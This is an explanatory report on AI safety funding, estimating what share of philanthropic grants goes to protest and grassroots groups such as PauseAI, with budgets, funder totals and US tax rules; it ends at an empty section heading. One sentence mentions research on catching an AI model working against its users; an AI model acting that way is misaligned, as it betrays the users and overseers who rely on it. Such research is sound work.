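# How Much AI Safety Money and Staff Go to Grassroots Organizing

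## Who pays for AI safety work and what counts as grassroots organizing

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. A fairly small group of philanthropists pays for most of this work outside AI companies and governments. Their money goes to researchers, think tanks, lobbyists and video makers, and a little goes to groups that recruit ordinary people to march, meet in local chapters or phone their representatives.

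Polls suggest the public is uneasy about AI. In a survey published in 2025, 72% of British respondents told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with it, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Yet one of the largest marches about AI risk so far, in London on November 21, 2026, drew about 1,000 people according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, and only hundreds according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Some people think AI protests are small because few people want to join one, however well organized (a demand-side explanation), while others think too little money and paid organizing has gone into them (a supply-side explanation).

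Testing the supply-side explanation requires knowing how much money and staff have gone into grassroots organizing, and that amount varies a good deal depending on which organizations are counted.

### Five kinds of work

Technical researchers try to make AI systems safer, for instance by finding ways to catch a model working against its users. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does this kind of research. Policy researchers work out what governments and companies should do and publish the results. The Institute for Law & AI, for example, studies the legal questions that AI raises.

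In insider lobbying, paid professionals persuade legislators and officials directly, without a public membership behind them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, works this way. Public communications aims to change opinion through media, video, books and advertising, without organizing the audience. For example, the Digital Media Accelerator at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants, funds people who make online content about AI risk.

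Grassroots mobilization means recruiting and organizing members of the public to act together, through protests, local groups, or mass calls and letters to legislators. PauseAI US, for example, wants an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI. It reports more than 50 volunteer-led local groups across 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers, and over 5,000 calls and emails.

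Public communications tries to change how people think about AI, for example through videos, while grassroots mobilization recruits people into groups such as chapters and gives them work to do. How a project is classified can shift a lot of money between the two categories. In July 2026, the US advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to raise support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). As described, the project is communications, so counting it as grassroots work would greatly overstate how much organizing takes place.

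Whether lobbying counts as grassroots depends on who meets with the legislator. A volunteer who asks for a meeting with her own member of Congress is part of a mobilization effort, even if a paid organizer trained her, while a professional who makes the same request on behalf of a nonprofit is an insider lobbyist. Until recently, the AI safety field relied heavily on professionals. Transformer describes the field's traditional approach as an "inside game", carried out by people working in AI companies, government and think tanks.

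### Narrow and broad counts

Few organizations do only one kind of work, so any estimate of the grassroots share needs a rule for which groups to count. A narrow count includes only groups whose main work is organizing the public around AI risk, such as PauseAI and Stop AI. A broad count also includes groups that organize supporters as one of several activities.

Only a broad count of grassroots organizing would include Encode. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, as a teenager, and it grew as a youth organization with chapters. Much of its best-known work since then has been legislative, including co-sponsoring SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A donation to Encode may well pay for someone to negotiate the text of a bill rather than for organizing by its chapters. ControlAI, a nonprofit that began in Britain, is similarly hard to classify because its staff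 brief parliamentarians in person, but it also gives supporters an online tool for writing to them.

Some groups do both grassroots organizing and other work. Counting their entire budgets overstates spending on organizing, and leaving them out understates it. Splitting each budget by activity would be better, but outsiders rarely have the figures to do it.

The narrow count has a milder version of the same problem. It treats all of PauseAI US as grassroots, although the organization names media as one of its three programs, alongside local groups and grassroots lobbying. Some of PauseAI UK's work also resembles the inside game. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes an event where activists heard from members of the European Parliament, and several activists then arranged meetings with their own representatives. The narrow count is therefore not a strict minimum for spending on protest.

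Other groups clearly organize the public, but it is unclear whether they count as AI safety groups. Irreplaceable, a US group, launched in August 2026. Its founders were climate activists, leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). On October 20 it held a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses. About two dozen people took part outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, some carrying signs about data centers and water. Of the group's three demands, which it calls a say, a stake and a slowdown, only the slowdown concerns AI systems that pose existential risks.

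Pull The Plug, a British grassroots group, is even further from the usual concerns of AI safety funders. It campaigns on misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environmental impact of data centers, and for democratic control of AI. It nonetheless helped PauseAI UK organize a London march of more than 300 people in February 2026, which a PauseAI (2026) press release called the largest protest yet focused specifically on AI. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the marchers that they had different concerns, from safety to labor to art, and did not agree on everything, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. In December Pull The Plug marched again, this time with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the turnout in the hundreds.

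Irreplaceable and Pull The Plug don't fit clearly under either definition. Organizing is their main work, so they don't belong in the "one activity among several" class, but AI risk in the safety field's sense is only part of what they organize about. Listing them separately and leaving them out of both counts is cleanest. They are still relevant to turnout, because they show that people who care little about extinction will sometimes march with people mainly concerned about it.

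### The protest groups

PauseAI started in the Netherlands in 2023. PauseAI Global, the international body, supports national groups and has an organized presence in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate organization whose executive director is Holly Elmore. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, says he was one of only two people at its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that by September 2026 tens of thousands of people had signed up within days, after a burst of news coverage about AI and human extinction. Signing up online takes a minute, so that figure is a better measure of interest than of membership.

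Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat an activist had purportedly made. Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, and that both groups publicly condemned violence.

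Another campaign, Stop the AI Race, held a march in San Francisco in spring 2026, which a participant described in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. The campaign also belongs in a narrow count of grassroots organizing, although a campaign that forms around a single march may have very little budget to add.

### The funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles more than a dozen funders, and warns that many of its numbers are best guesses from public information. These are the ones that matter most for what follows:

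- Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder, with about $409 million in grants in 2025, and draws mainly on Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started in 2011.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has since 2019 run grant rounds in which part-time evaluators recommend how to give away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.
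- Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises very wealthy donors on where to give, and also runs funds of its own.
- The Future of Life Institute, best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, made $7.08 million in grants in 2025.
- The Long-Term Future Fund made mostly small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until August 2026, when its parent organization closed it and opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place.
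- Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is a website where anyone can post a project in public and ask for money, either from donors or from "regrantors", people who give away a budget that someone else has supplied.

Some of the funders on this list share a source of money. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF in 2026 and supplied nearly half of the money in its main round, so he now funds both Coefficient Giving and a large part of SFF.

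Regranting, the practice of passing a donor's money through a second fund, can cause the same money to be counted twice. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund that Tallinn and Moskovitz also support. Adding the two funds' total spending together would count that $2 million twice. Small grants to protest groups are especially likely to be double-counted because they often come through platforms and pooled funds, and an error of even $100,000 would distort the total for a group with a tiny budget.

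### What US law allows

Tax law is an obvious candidate for why American philanthropists might avoid grassroots groups, and it does restrict some of what those groups do.

Most US nonprofits in this field take one of two legal forms, each named after a section of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) charity can offer its donors a tax deduction, but it must keep its lobbying within limits and stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) social welfare organization can lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose and do some electoral work, but gifts to it are not deductible as charitable donations. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action warned politicians in October 2026 that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. PauseAI US could not do the same because it is a 501(c)(3).

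By default, lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. Most charities can replace this vague limit with a fixed schedule by making a 501(h) election. The charity may then spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its annual spending on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. No more than a quarter of that allowance may go to grassroots lobbying. A charity that spends $500,000 a year on its charitable purposes can therefore spend up to $100,000 on lobbying, including up to $25,000 on grassroots lobbying.

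The cap on grassroots lobbying restricts groups that organize the public less than it may seem to, because the tax code defines the term narrowly. Under the 501(h) rules, a message to the general public usually counts only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it, and encourages people to contact legislators or their staff about it. When a charity asks its own members to contact Congress, that counts as direct lobbying, which falls under the larger allowance. The limits apply to what the charity spends, so an afternoon of phone calls by unpaid volunteers uses up very little of its allowance.

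Most AI protests fall outside the definition of lobbying. The London march of February 2026 asked the chief executives of AI companies to back a pause in public, and demands on companies are not lobbying. PauseAI US's main demand, a treaty, counts as legislation under Treasury regulations only once the US government has begun to negotiate one that would go to the Senate. But PauseAI US also runs phone campaigns, and it says that 500 of the calls it prompted were aimed at stopping a move in Congress to override state AI laws, known as federal preemption. Those calls are lobbying on any reading, and the staff time behind them would count towards the limit. The sums can still be modest. The group was trying to raise $10,000 for two years of software to run such campaigns.

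Private foundations such as Good Ventures face a stricter rule, under which they must pay a tax on any grant they earmark for lobbying, so in practice they don't make such grants. They may still give general support to a public charity that lobbies, or fund a specific project up to the cost of its non-lobbying parts. Grants to PauseAI's groups abroad involve extra paperwork, which foundations handle routinely for other foreign grantees. Large donors can also give through other kinds of organizations. Open Philanthropy, for example, had a 501(c)(4) affiliate, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which could support work that a foundation could not.

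Charities are sometimes more cautious than the law requires. According to Manifund, the outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund said it closed partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. Similar friction could well prevent a protest group from getting a grant that the law permits.

Tax law doesn't limit how much a charity may spend on organizers and protests, provided that it isn't lobbying on a bill or backing a candidate in the process. But a charity can lose its tax-exempt status by urging people to break the law. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service denied that status to an antiwar group committed to nonviolence because its main activity was sponsoring demonstrations at which it urged people to violate local ordinances. That ruling is an obstacle for a group like Stop AI if blockades are its main activity,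 but much less of one for PauseAI.

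## What the protest groups have raised and spent

PauseAI's three main organizations cost roughly $700,000 a year to run in 2026. PauseAI Global needed at least $300,000 a year, and PauseAI UK about £100,000 (around $130,000). PauseAI US put its costs at just under $300,000 a year in late 2024, and it had three employees both then and in mid-2026. The total mixes years, uses PauseAI Global's bare minimum, and leaves out national chapters that raise their own money, such as PauseAI France.

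That total excludes Stop AI, and the comparisons further down exclude Encode and ControlAI, because the research is unfinished. The omissions don't mean that the three groups' budgets are small or secret.

### PauseAI Global

PauseAI was a volunteer group with no legal entity until it founded a Dutch charity, Stichting PauseAI, on February 13, 2024. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, the charity's first bookkeeping period runs from that day to the end of 2025, with an annual report to follow within six months. One set of accounts therefore covers almost two years, which makes it hard to separate 2024 income from 2025 income.

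An unconfirmed tally puts PauseAI Global's income from 2023 to December 2025 at about €715,000. On that tally, the Future of Life Institute gave €422,961 in 2025, or 59% of the total. Greg Colbourn, a private donor, gave about €95,000 and SFF about €9,500, which leaves roughly €188,000 from everyone else. The Colbourn figure is plausible because in late 2024 he gave $90,000 to PauseAI US and wrote in a comment on the PauseAI US (2024) appeal that he intended to give PauseAI Global a similar amount.

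Around June 2026, two PauseAI Global leaders, da Rui and Fournes, published an appeal for funds titled *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They put the group's total budget since 2023 at less than $600,000 and expected its money to run out in October 2026.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the tally. The €715,000 is roughly $800,000, so about $200,000 should have been left in June 2026 even if nothing had come in that year. At $300,000 a year, that would last eight months, yet the group expected to run out in four. It may have been spending well above its minimum, or the two figures may cover different things. For example, one may include grants that a donor had promised but not yet paid.

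If the tally is right, PauseAI Global depends heavily on the Future of Life Institute, which in turn depends heavily on Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The institute says Buterin is its largest donor by far and has no role in its decisions. PauseAI also can't count on the institute to keep giving at the same rate. The institute's audited accounts show $2.9 million in cash and $4.3 million in net assets at the end of 2025, well below the $7.08 million it made in grants that year (Future of Life Institute, 2026). However, those figures don't include the assets of its related organizations.

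Early on, PauseAI Global spent little on salaries. In an undated roadmap, PauseAI reported that almost everyone worked for free and that it had around €90,000 in the bank. It had given more than €40,000 in "microgrants" to volunteers' projects. According to PauseAI's donation page, donations also paid for volunteer stipends, support for national and local chapters, and rooms, catering and travel for events. Some went on software, online advertising and the notary who set up the charity.

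PauseAI also obtained a Google grant for nonprofits, which provides $10,000 a month in free search ads rather than cash. If used in full, the grant would be worth $120,000 a year, about three times what the roadmap recorded for all microgrants to date. PauseAI's volunteers protest outside Google DeepMind, whose parent company's main business is advertising.

PauseAI's volunteer stipends are too small to serve as a wage. In December 2025 the group ran a campaign, with matching from other donors, to raise €21,000 in stipends for at least ten volunteers in 2026. Split among ten people, that is between €2,100 and €4,200 each for the year, depending on whether the target included the matching money. This might cover a volunteer's train fares and a few weeks off work.

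PauseAI Global changed how it spends money after new leaders took over in December 2025. It hired an executive team and several country organizers and began using Activoice, an online tool that lets people email their representatives in under a minute. About 80 people from 15 countries came to its training conference in Brussels in February 2026. *One year of PauseAI UK* credits a volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, with initiating and funding it.

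The cash figures understate the groups' effort because they leave out unpaid work. Fournes worked full-time for PauseAI for two years without pay, mostly building the French chapter, and the charity's board members are also unpaid. Copying PauseAI with hired staff would have cost far more than $600,000.

### The 2024 funding gap at PauseAI US

In November 2024, PauseAI US announced that it had money only until the end of the year. Holly Elmore, its executive director, wrote that the group had needed little dedicated fundraising until then. SFF had already given the group several "speculation grants", quick awards made outside its main round, and she was surprised when it gave nothing in the main round.

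PauseAI US asked for $150,000 to keep going until mid-2025. It budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries, $7,500 to $15,000 for events and about $24,000 for operating costs such as bookkeeping, insurance and software. Salaries made up almost nine-tenths of the budget, and events about 3% to 5%. For the first half of 2025, the group planned a protest every quarter, flyering and a social event every month, and at least two events to teach the public about lobbying.

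Those salaries paid for some lobbying as well as organizing. Felix De Simone, the organizing director, ran grassroots workshops where members of the public wrote to legislators, but he also lobbied Congress himself. He had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August 2024 and planned to reach more than 50 others within six months. These meetings are closer to insider lobbying than to grassroots mobilization, although Elmore argued that their authority came from the group's public support.

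Colbourn made the largest contribution toward filling the gap, giving one bitcoin, worth $90,000 at the time, through Manifund. Avoiding UK capital gains tax on it let him give about 32% more. The appeal raised $100,000 in all, so on these figures he supplied about nine-tenths of it. At the budgeted rate of spending, $100,000 would have lasted about four months, to the end of April 2025, two months short of the goal.

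The group evidently found more money, since it was still operating in 2026. One known source is a $200,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, whose *PauseAI US* (2026) describes it as support for raising public awareness and building community engagement. The entry, published in May 2026, does not give the award date. At the 2024 budget, the grant would pay for about eight months of work.

The same $100,000 could easily be counted three times, as Colbourn's gift plus some smaller ones, as the total of a Manifund appeal, and as a grant in US tax filings. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile compiled from those filings, lists a single grant of $100,000 from Manifold for Charity, the legal entity behind Manifund, for "PauseAI US 2025 through Q2". The profile omits the Future of Life Institute's $200,000 and SFF's speculation grants.

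Manifund acted as a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a group that doesn't yet have charitable status, and charged 5%. PauseAI US has since gained its own charitable status and moved its fundraising elsewhere to save on fees. Charitable status affects who can give. One prospective donor, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, considered PauseAI US partly because most of the money he wanted to give was in a donor-advised fund, an account from which US donors can make grants to registered charities.

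PauseAI US has also raised much smaller amounts. Its appeal for $10,000 to buy campaign software had brought in $6,375 from nine supporters, an average of about $700 each. Even the full $10,000 would pay for less than two weeks of the organization's work.

### PauseAI UK

PauseAI UK had no income of its own for most of its existence. PauseAI Global paid all of its expenses, including staff, until 2026, so adding PauseAI UK's earlier costs to PauseAI Global's would count the same money twice. PauseAI then became a federation in which national chapters are separate legal entities and raise their own funds. PauseAI Global could support the British chapter only until the end of June 2026.

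PauseAI UK was spending around £100,000 a year, and in June it had to find that money from new donors almost immediately. It had raised about £5,000 since publishing its review of the year, according to a comment posted below the review. In an undated Manifund appeal for staff salaries and core expenses, the chapter reported about £13,000 in individual donations over the previous two months and enough money left for around three months at its minimum rate of spending. Those donations covered roughly three-quarters of its usual spending for two months, which is nearly £17,000.

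Da Rui and Fournes described PauseAI France as PauseAI's first self-sustaining chapter, with more than 100 paying members, employees on its own payroll and ten new local groups since December 2025. Membership fees could make a chapter less dependent on a few philanthropists, though 100 members would each have to pay a lot to fund even one full-time salary.

### What PauseAI planned to do with more money

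PauseAI has published two sets of funding scenarios, one in its early roadmap and one in its 2026 appeal. In the roadmap, each level includes everything in the levels before it.

| Plan | Budget | What PauseAI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Early roadmap | No new money | Hire an organizing director, help local groups form, hold protests and letter-writing workshops |
| Early roadmap | €200,000 | Add a social media director, a video creator and a web designer; spend more on advertising and microgrants |
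| Early roadmap | €600,000 | Add directors for campaigns, press and policy; greatly increase advertising and microgrants |
| Early roadmap | €1.2 million or more | Give chapters more money and hire a public relations agency for an international media campaign |
| 2026 appeal | $300,000 a year | Keep the executive team and hold two conferences a year |
| 2026 appeal | About $1 million a year | Add two regional organizers and directors for operations, policy and fundraising; support new chapters, especially in Asia |
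| 2026 appeal | About $3.5 million a year | Employ five regional organizers, public affairs staff, a content team and a chief of staff; run paid campaigns; give chapters about ten times as much |

PauseAI's minimum budget has risen because it now has an executive team to pay. According to its early roadmap, it could continue on its savings because hardly anyone was on the payroll. By 2026 it needed $300,000 a year to survive, more than its average annual spending since 2023.

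Much of the extra money in both plans would go to work other than organizing. The first three hires at the €200,000 level are all in public communications, and only two of the five new posts at the $1 million level are regional organizers. Only part of an extra $700,000 a year for PauseAI would therefore pay for organizing, though the other hires might well make the organizers more effective, and a federation that covers more than 15 countries needs someone to run its operations.

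Fournes estimated a more than 80% chance that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years if its resources grew tenfold. He made that estimate while asking for money, and PauseAI had never run on anything close to such a budget. It has shown it can organize conferences and marches cheaply, but it is much less certain that it could hire and manage a staff many times larger that quickly.

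### How short runways affect hiring

A group's runway is how long it can keep going on the money it already has. A director with four months of runway can't honestly promise anyone a year's work. Experienced organizers with other offers are the most likely to turn down a job that insecure, so the group may hire people who can afford the risk or who believe in the cause enough to take it.

Short runways also take up staff time. In late 2024, the three employees of PauseAI US were Elmore, De Simone and a director of operations. In mid-2026 the third was a development director, so one of the group's three paid posts was mainly for raising money. That may have been a sensible choice for a group that had come within weeks of running out of money.

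PauseAI Global included a fundraising director in its $1 million plan so that it would be "never again one grant away from closing". It reported that around 200 people a month were applying to volunteer and that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in. A new organizer has to learn the job before taking on many of those volunteers, so a grant that arrives a month before a group runs out of money helps less than the same grant six months earlier.

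Vael Gates, who used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy and founded the group Humans in Control, argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that a lack of money can give organizations a "scarcity mindset", so that they hold back when they might otherwise act ambitiously. This is Gates's judgment, and the effect would be difficult to measure.

Groups with short runways can still hire. PauseAI Global hired its executive team and country organizers in the months before its money was due to run out. The new employees shared the risk, since they could have lost their jobs within the year.

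Stipends avoid the problem because they commit a group to much less than a salary does. In 2024 Elmore criticized PauseAI Global for preferring stipends. She wanted to hire employees who would coordinate volunteers for a set program of protests and grassroots lobbying. She pointed out that PauseAI Global had no full-time employees, while PauseAI US had three. She was competing for the same donors and said she was biased. But PauseAI Global later decided to hire organizers, which suggests that it came to accept at least part of her argument.

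### Irreplaceable and Pull The Plug

Irreplaceable, which organizes people around AI but is in neither count, was offering $2,000 a week in late summer 2026 (Wise, 2026, *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*). That would be $104,000 over a full year, compared with an average of about $87,000 in PauseAI US's 2024 salary budget. Even the higher estimate of a PauseAI volunteer's annual stipend is less than three weeks' pay at Irreplaceable.

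The weekly rate alone isn't enough to calculate Irreplaceable's budget, which also depends on how many people it hired and for how long. Paying ten people for the eight weeks before the October walkout, for example, would have cost $160,000. It is also unclear how much of the pay was for organizing. The walkout was clearly organizing, but Wise describes the paid work as part of a media campaign.

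Wise also connects Irreplaceable to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money. One of the campaign's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, but that doesn't establish who pays for the campaign, and Wise is openly suspicious of it.

The British group Pull The Plug raises money from memberships, foundations and individuals. Its *About Us* lists a team of five, two of whom have "campaigner" in their job titles. Both campaigners work on universities, and one also helps plan the group's national demonstration. The other three handle content, technology and media, with some campaigning, so organizing is a large part of the team's work.

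### Income since September 2026

On September 9, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk rose sharply over the following days (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI that month. If 10,000 of them had given £10 each, they would have raised enough to run PauseAI UK for a year.

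How much the new supporters gave is still unknown. Annual accounts are slow to appear, and US charities that follow the calendar year don't have to file their 2026 tax returns until May 2027 at the earliest. PauseAI Global had expected to run out of money in October, so the surge would have been very useful if some of the new supporters quickly became donors.

Some evidence suggests that the shortage continued. In late November, more than two months after Coxon resigned, Gates still called grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, and thought new money would be most useful within weeks. Her article is a roundup of groups seeking money and volunteers, and most of them wrote their own entries, so it was likely to present them as needing more.

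Political campaigns attracted money that autumn. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported on the spending in mid-October. Two days later, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described AI safety PACs, committees that raise and spend money on elections, as a major funding force. Their rise doesn't prove that they took donations away from protest groups. Donors who wanted to influence the November midterms had a deadline, and most protest groups couldn't have spent the money on candidates.

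In a 2026 statement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI withdrew its support from the leadership of PauseAI US over what it saw as attacks on people's character. Some readers defended Elmore, and one predicted that PauseAI US would probably close for lack of funding. That was a guess, but most of PauseAI US's known funding came from Colbourn and the Future of Life Institute, so losing a few donors would leave it short again.

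## The share of the money

In 2025, about 0.16% of AI safety grant money went to groups whose main work is organizing the public, with a plausible range of 0.08% to 0.26%. Counting groups more broadly gives a larger share, but how much larger depends on the budgets of Encode and ControlAI.

The calculation has five steps: choose a year, add up the AI safety grants, remove double counting and grants for other causes, sort the recipients by type of work, and divide the amount that went to grassroots organizing by the total.

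### Adding up the grants

Grassroots income and total grants need to come from the same year because funding has grown so quickly. The latest complete year is 2025. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, roughly a ninth of what Coefficient Giving's public lists show for 2025. Dividing a protest group's 2025 income by the 2023 figure would make its share look about nine times as large as it was.

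The totals below come from Manifund's running list of funders as of November 1, 2026. Several are estimates, and most of the 2026 figures are what funders planned or expected to give.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
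| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which fills urgent gaps | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, replaced by the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
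| Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit that pools donors' money | No figure | $100 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organization | $0 | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, based in Berlin | No figure | $10 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The table omits the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI Global's largest known funder. The total has to include the institute's $7.08 million in 2025 grants, since the grassroots figure includes its grant to PauseAI Global. Astralis may be a bigger omission, since it distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and some of that may have been in 2025.

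Coefficient Giving's $409 million comes from two of its funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3 million. The Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund lists another 43, worth $85.0 million. Not all of the GCR fund's grant money is for AI, so the $409 million somewhat overstates AI safety funding.

### What the public lists leave out

Coefficient Giving's lists also omit some very large grants. In July 2026 it announced $160 million for Resolution, an AI safety organization. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calls this Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, but the public database didn't include it that autumn. The database also lacked a grant to Redwood Research of more than $70 million over two years, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting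 on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts the Redwood grant at $36 million, which may be the amount for one year.

Those three grants became public in 2026, but the 2025 list looks incomplete too. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. That is $27 million more than the Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists for that year, even though the fund also pays for policy work. The gap could be smaller if some of the field-building money came from the GCR Opportunities Fund.

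Some grants appear in the lists months late, and others seem to move between years or funds. In the second half of September 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. That $12 million revision is more than ten times what protest groups probably received in all of 2025.

Other funders publish less. AISTOF doesn't release yearly totals, so its $15 million for 2025 is an estimate. Trace, Manifund's grants database, lists recipients for only 9% of the money Manifund estimates AISTOF has given since 2023. If 1% of the $75 million from AISTOF and Longview had gone to protest groups, their income would have nearly doubled.

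The safest way to find grants that funders haven't announced is to ask the recipients. PauseAI Global's income figures, for example, should include a gift from AISTOF even if AISTOF never announced it. The estimate below therefore uses the groups' own figures for grassroots money where possible, and funders' lists mainly for the overall total.

Anyone can download and filter the data in Trace, which by November 2026 covered $3.5 billion in AI safety funding and more than 4,900 grants. *Announcing Trace* explains that the database includes rough estimates, marked as such, where funders publish nothing. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and may have made mistakes. Those mistakes would hardly affect the total, but mislabeling one $1 million grant as protest funding would more than double the grassroots figure.

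### Removing double counting and other causes

Regranted money should count only once, under the original donor. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs a grant program for academics and independent researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, the money comes from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, so the total should include that grant but not the grants FAR.AI makes from it.

BlueDot Impact will cause similar double counting in 2026. Coefficient Giving awarded it $25.6 million over three years in 2025, and BlueDot itself had made about $9 million in grants by November 2026. Some money passes through even more organizations. AISTOF sent $1.75 million through Manifund's website in 2025, so that sum appears in both organizations' totals.

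Taking Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund out of the 2025 total lowers it by about $7 million, or about 1%. This slightly overcorrects for double counting, because some of that money came from individual donors who aren't counted elsewhere. Manifund doubts that overlaps matter much overall.

Multi-year grants affect the share more. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a two-year grant of $11.5 million to that think tank in 2025. Coefficient Giving's list counts the whole grant under 2025, while a protest group's annual budget covers one year of work. If only half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant money paid for work that year, the grassroots share would be about 0.25% rather than 0.16%.

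Grants for other causes are easiest to remove from SFF's total. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigned each of 89 recipients to one or two causes after a review of their websites. Grants to groups that clearly worked mainly on AI came to $28.2 million, or $30.6 million with every group that did some AI work included. The best guess was the midpoint, $29.4 million. Most of the rest went to biosecurity, fertility, longevity and other causes.

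### A first upper limit

PauseAI Global reported about $800,000 in income from 2023 to December 2025, equal to 0.2% of the grants Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 alone. PauseAI Global's share of all AI safety funding in 2025 must have been lower, because the $800,000 covers nearly three years and Coefficient Giving is only one funder.

This limit applies only to PauseAI Global, so the estimate for all protest groups could be above or below 0.2%.

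### The estimate for 2025

The low, middle and high cases below all use the narrow count.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | $470,000 | $580,000 | $800,000 |
| PauseAI US | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Stop AI and self-funded national chapters | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| All grassroots money | $470,000 | $880,000 | $1.3 million |
| All AI safety grants | $600 million | $561 million | $503 million |
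| Grassroots share | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

The low case includes only the Future of Life Institute's grant to PauseAI Global, the only large payment dated 2025 in the group's tally. This estimate is almost certainly too low, because PauseAI US was also paying staff that year.

The middle case adds a third of what PauseAI Global received from everyone else over the three years, plus one year of PauseAI US's costs, based on its late-2024 budget. PauseAI UK's costs don't need a separate line because PauseAI Global paid them in 2025.

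The high case assumes that PauseAI Global received all of its reported income in 2025. The $200,000 for Stop AI and self-funded chapters is an assumption not based on any accounts.

The middle case for total AI safety grants starts with the full $409 million that Coefficient Giving lists. That figure includes some grants for other causes and omits some AI grants, but these errors at least partly cancel out. The middle case then adds grants from Longview, Macroscopic, AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute, along with SFF's AI grants.

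The high case replaces the $409 million with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving said it had committed. The low case adds SFF's grants for other causes, the money that passed through Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and the $27 million that may be missing from the lists.

The highest estimate of total AI safety grants is about a fifth larger than the lowest, while the highest estimate of grassroots money is nearly three times the lowest. Better financial accounts from a few small groups would therefore improve the estimate of the grassroots share more than a perfect list of Coefficient Giving's grants would.

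Using a broad count could make a much bigger difference. Encode's 2025 grant from SFF was $516,000, and adding it to the middle case raises the share to about 0.25%. That still leaves out Encode's other income and everything ControlAI spent. Every extra $1 million adds a little under 0.2 percentage points, so if the two groups had spent a hypothetical $10 million between them, the share would be about 1.9%. The broad share could therefore be many times the narrow one and still be very small.

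### The 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund

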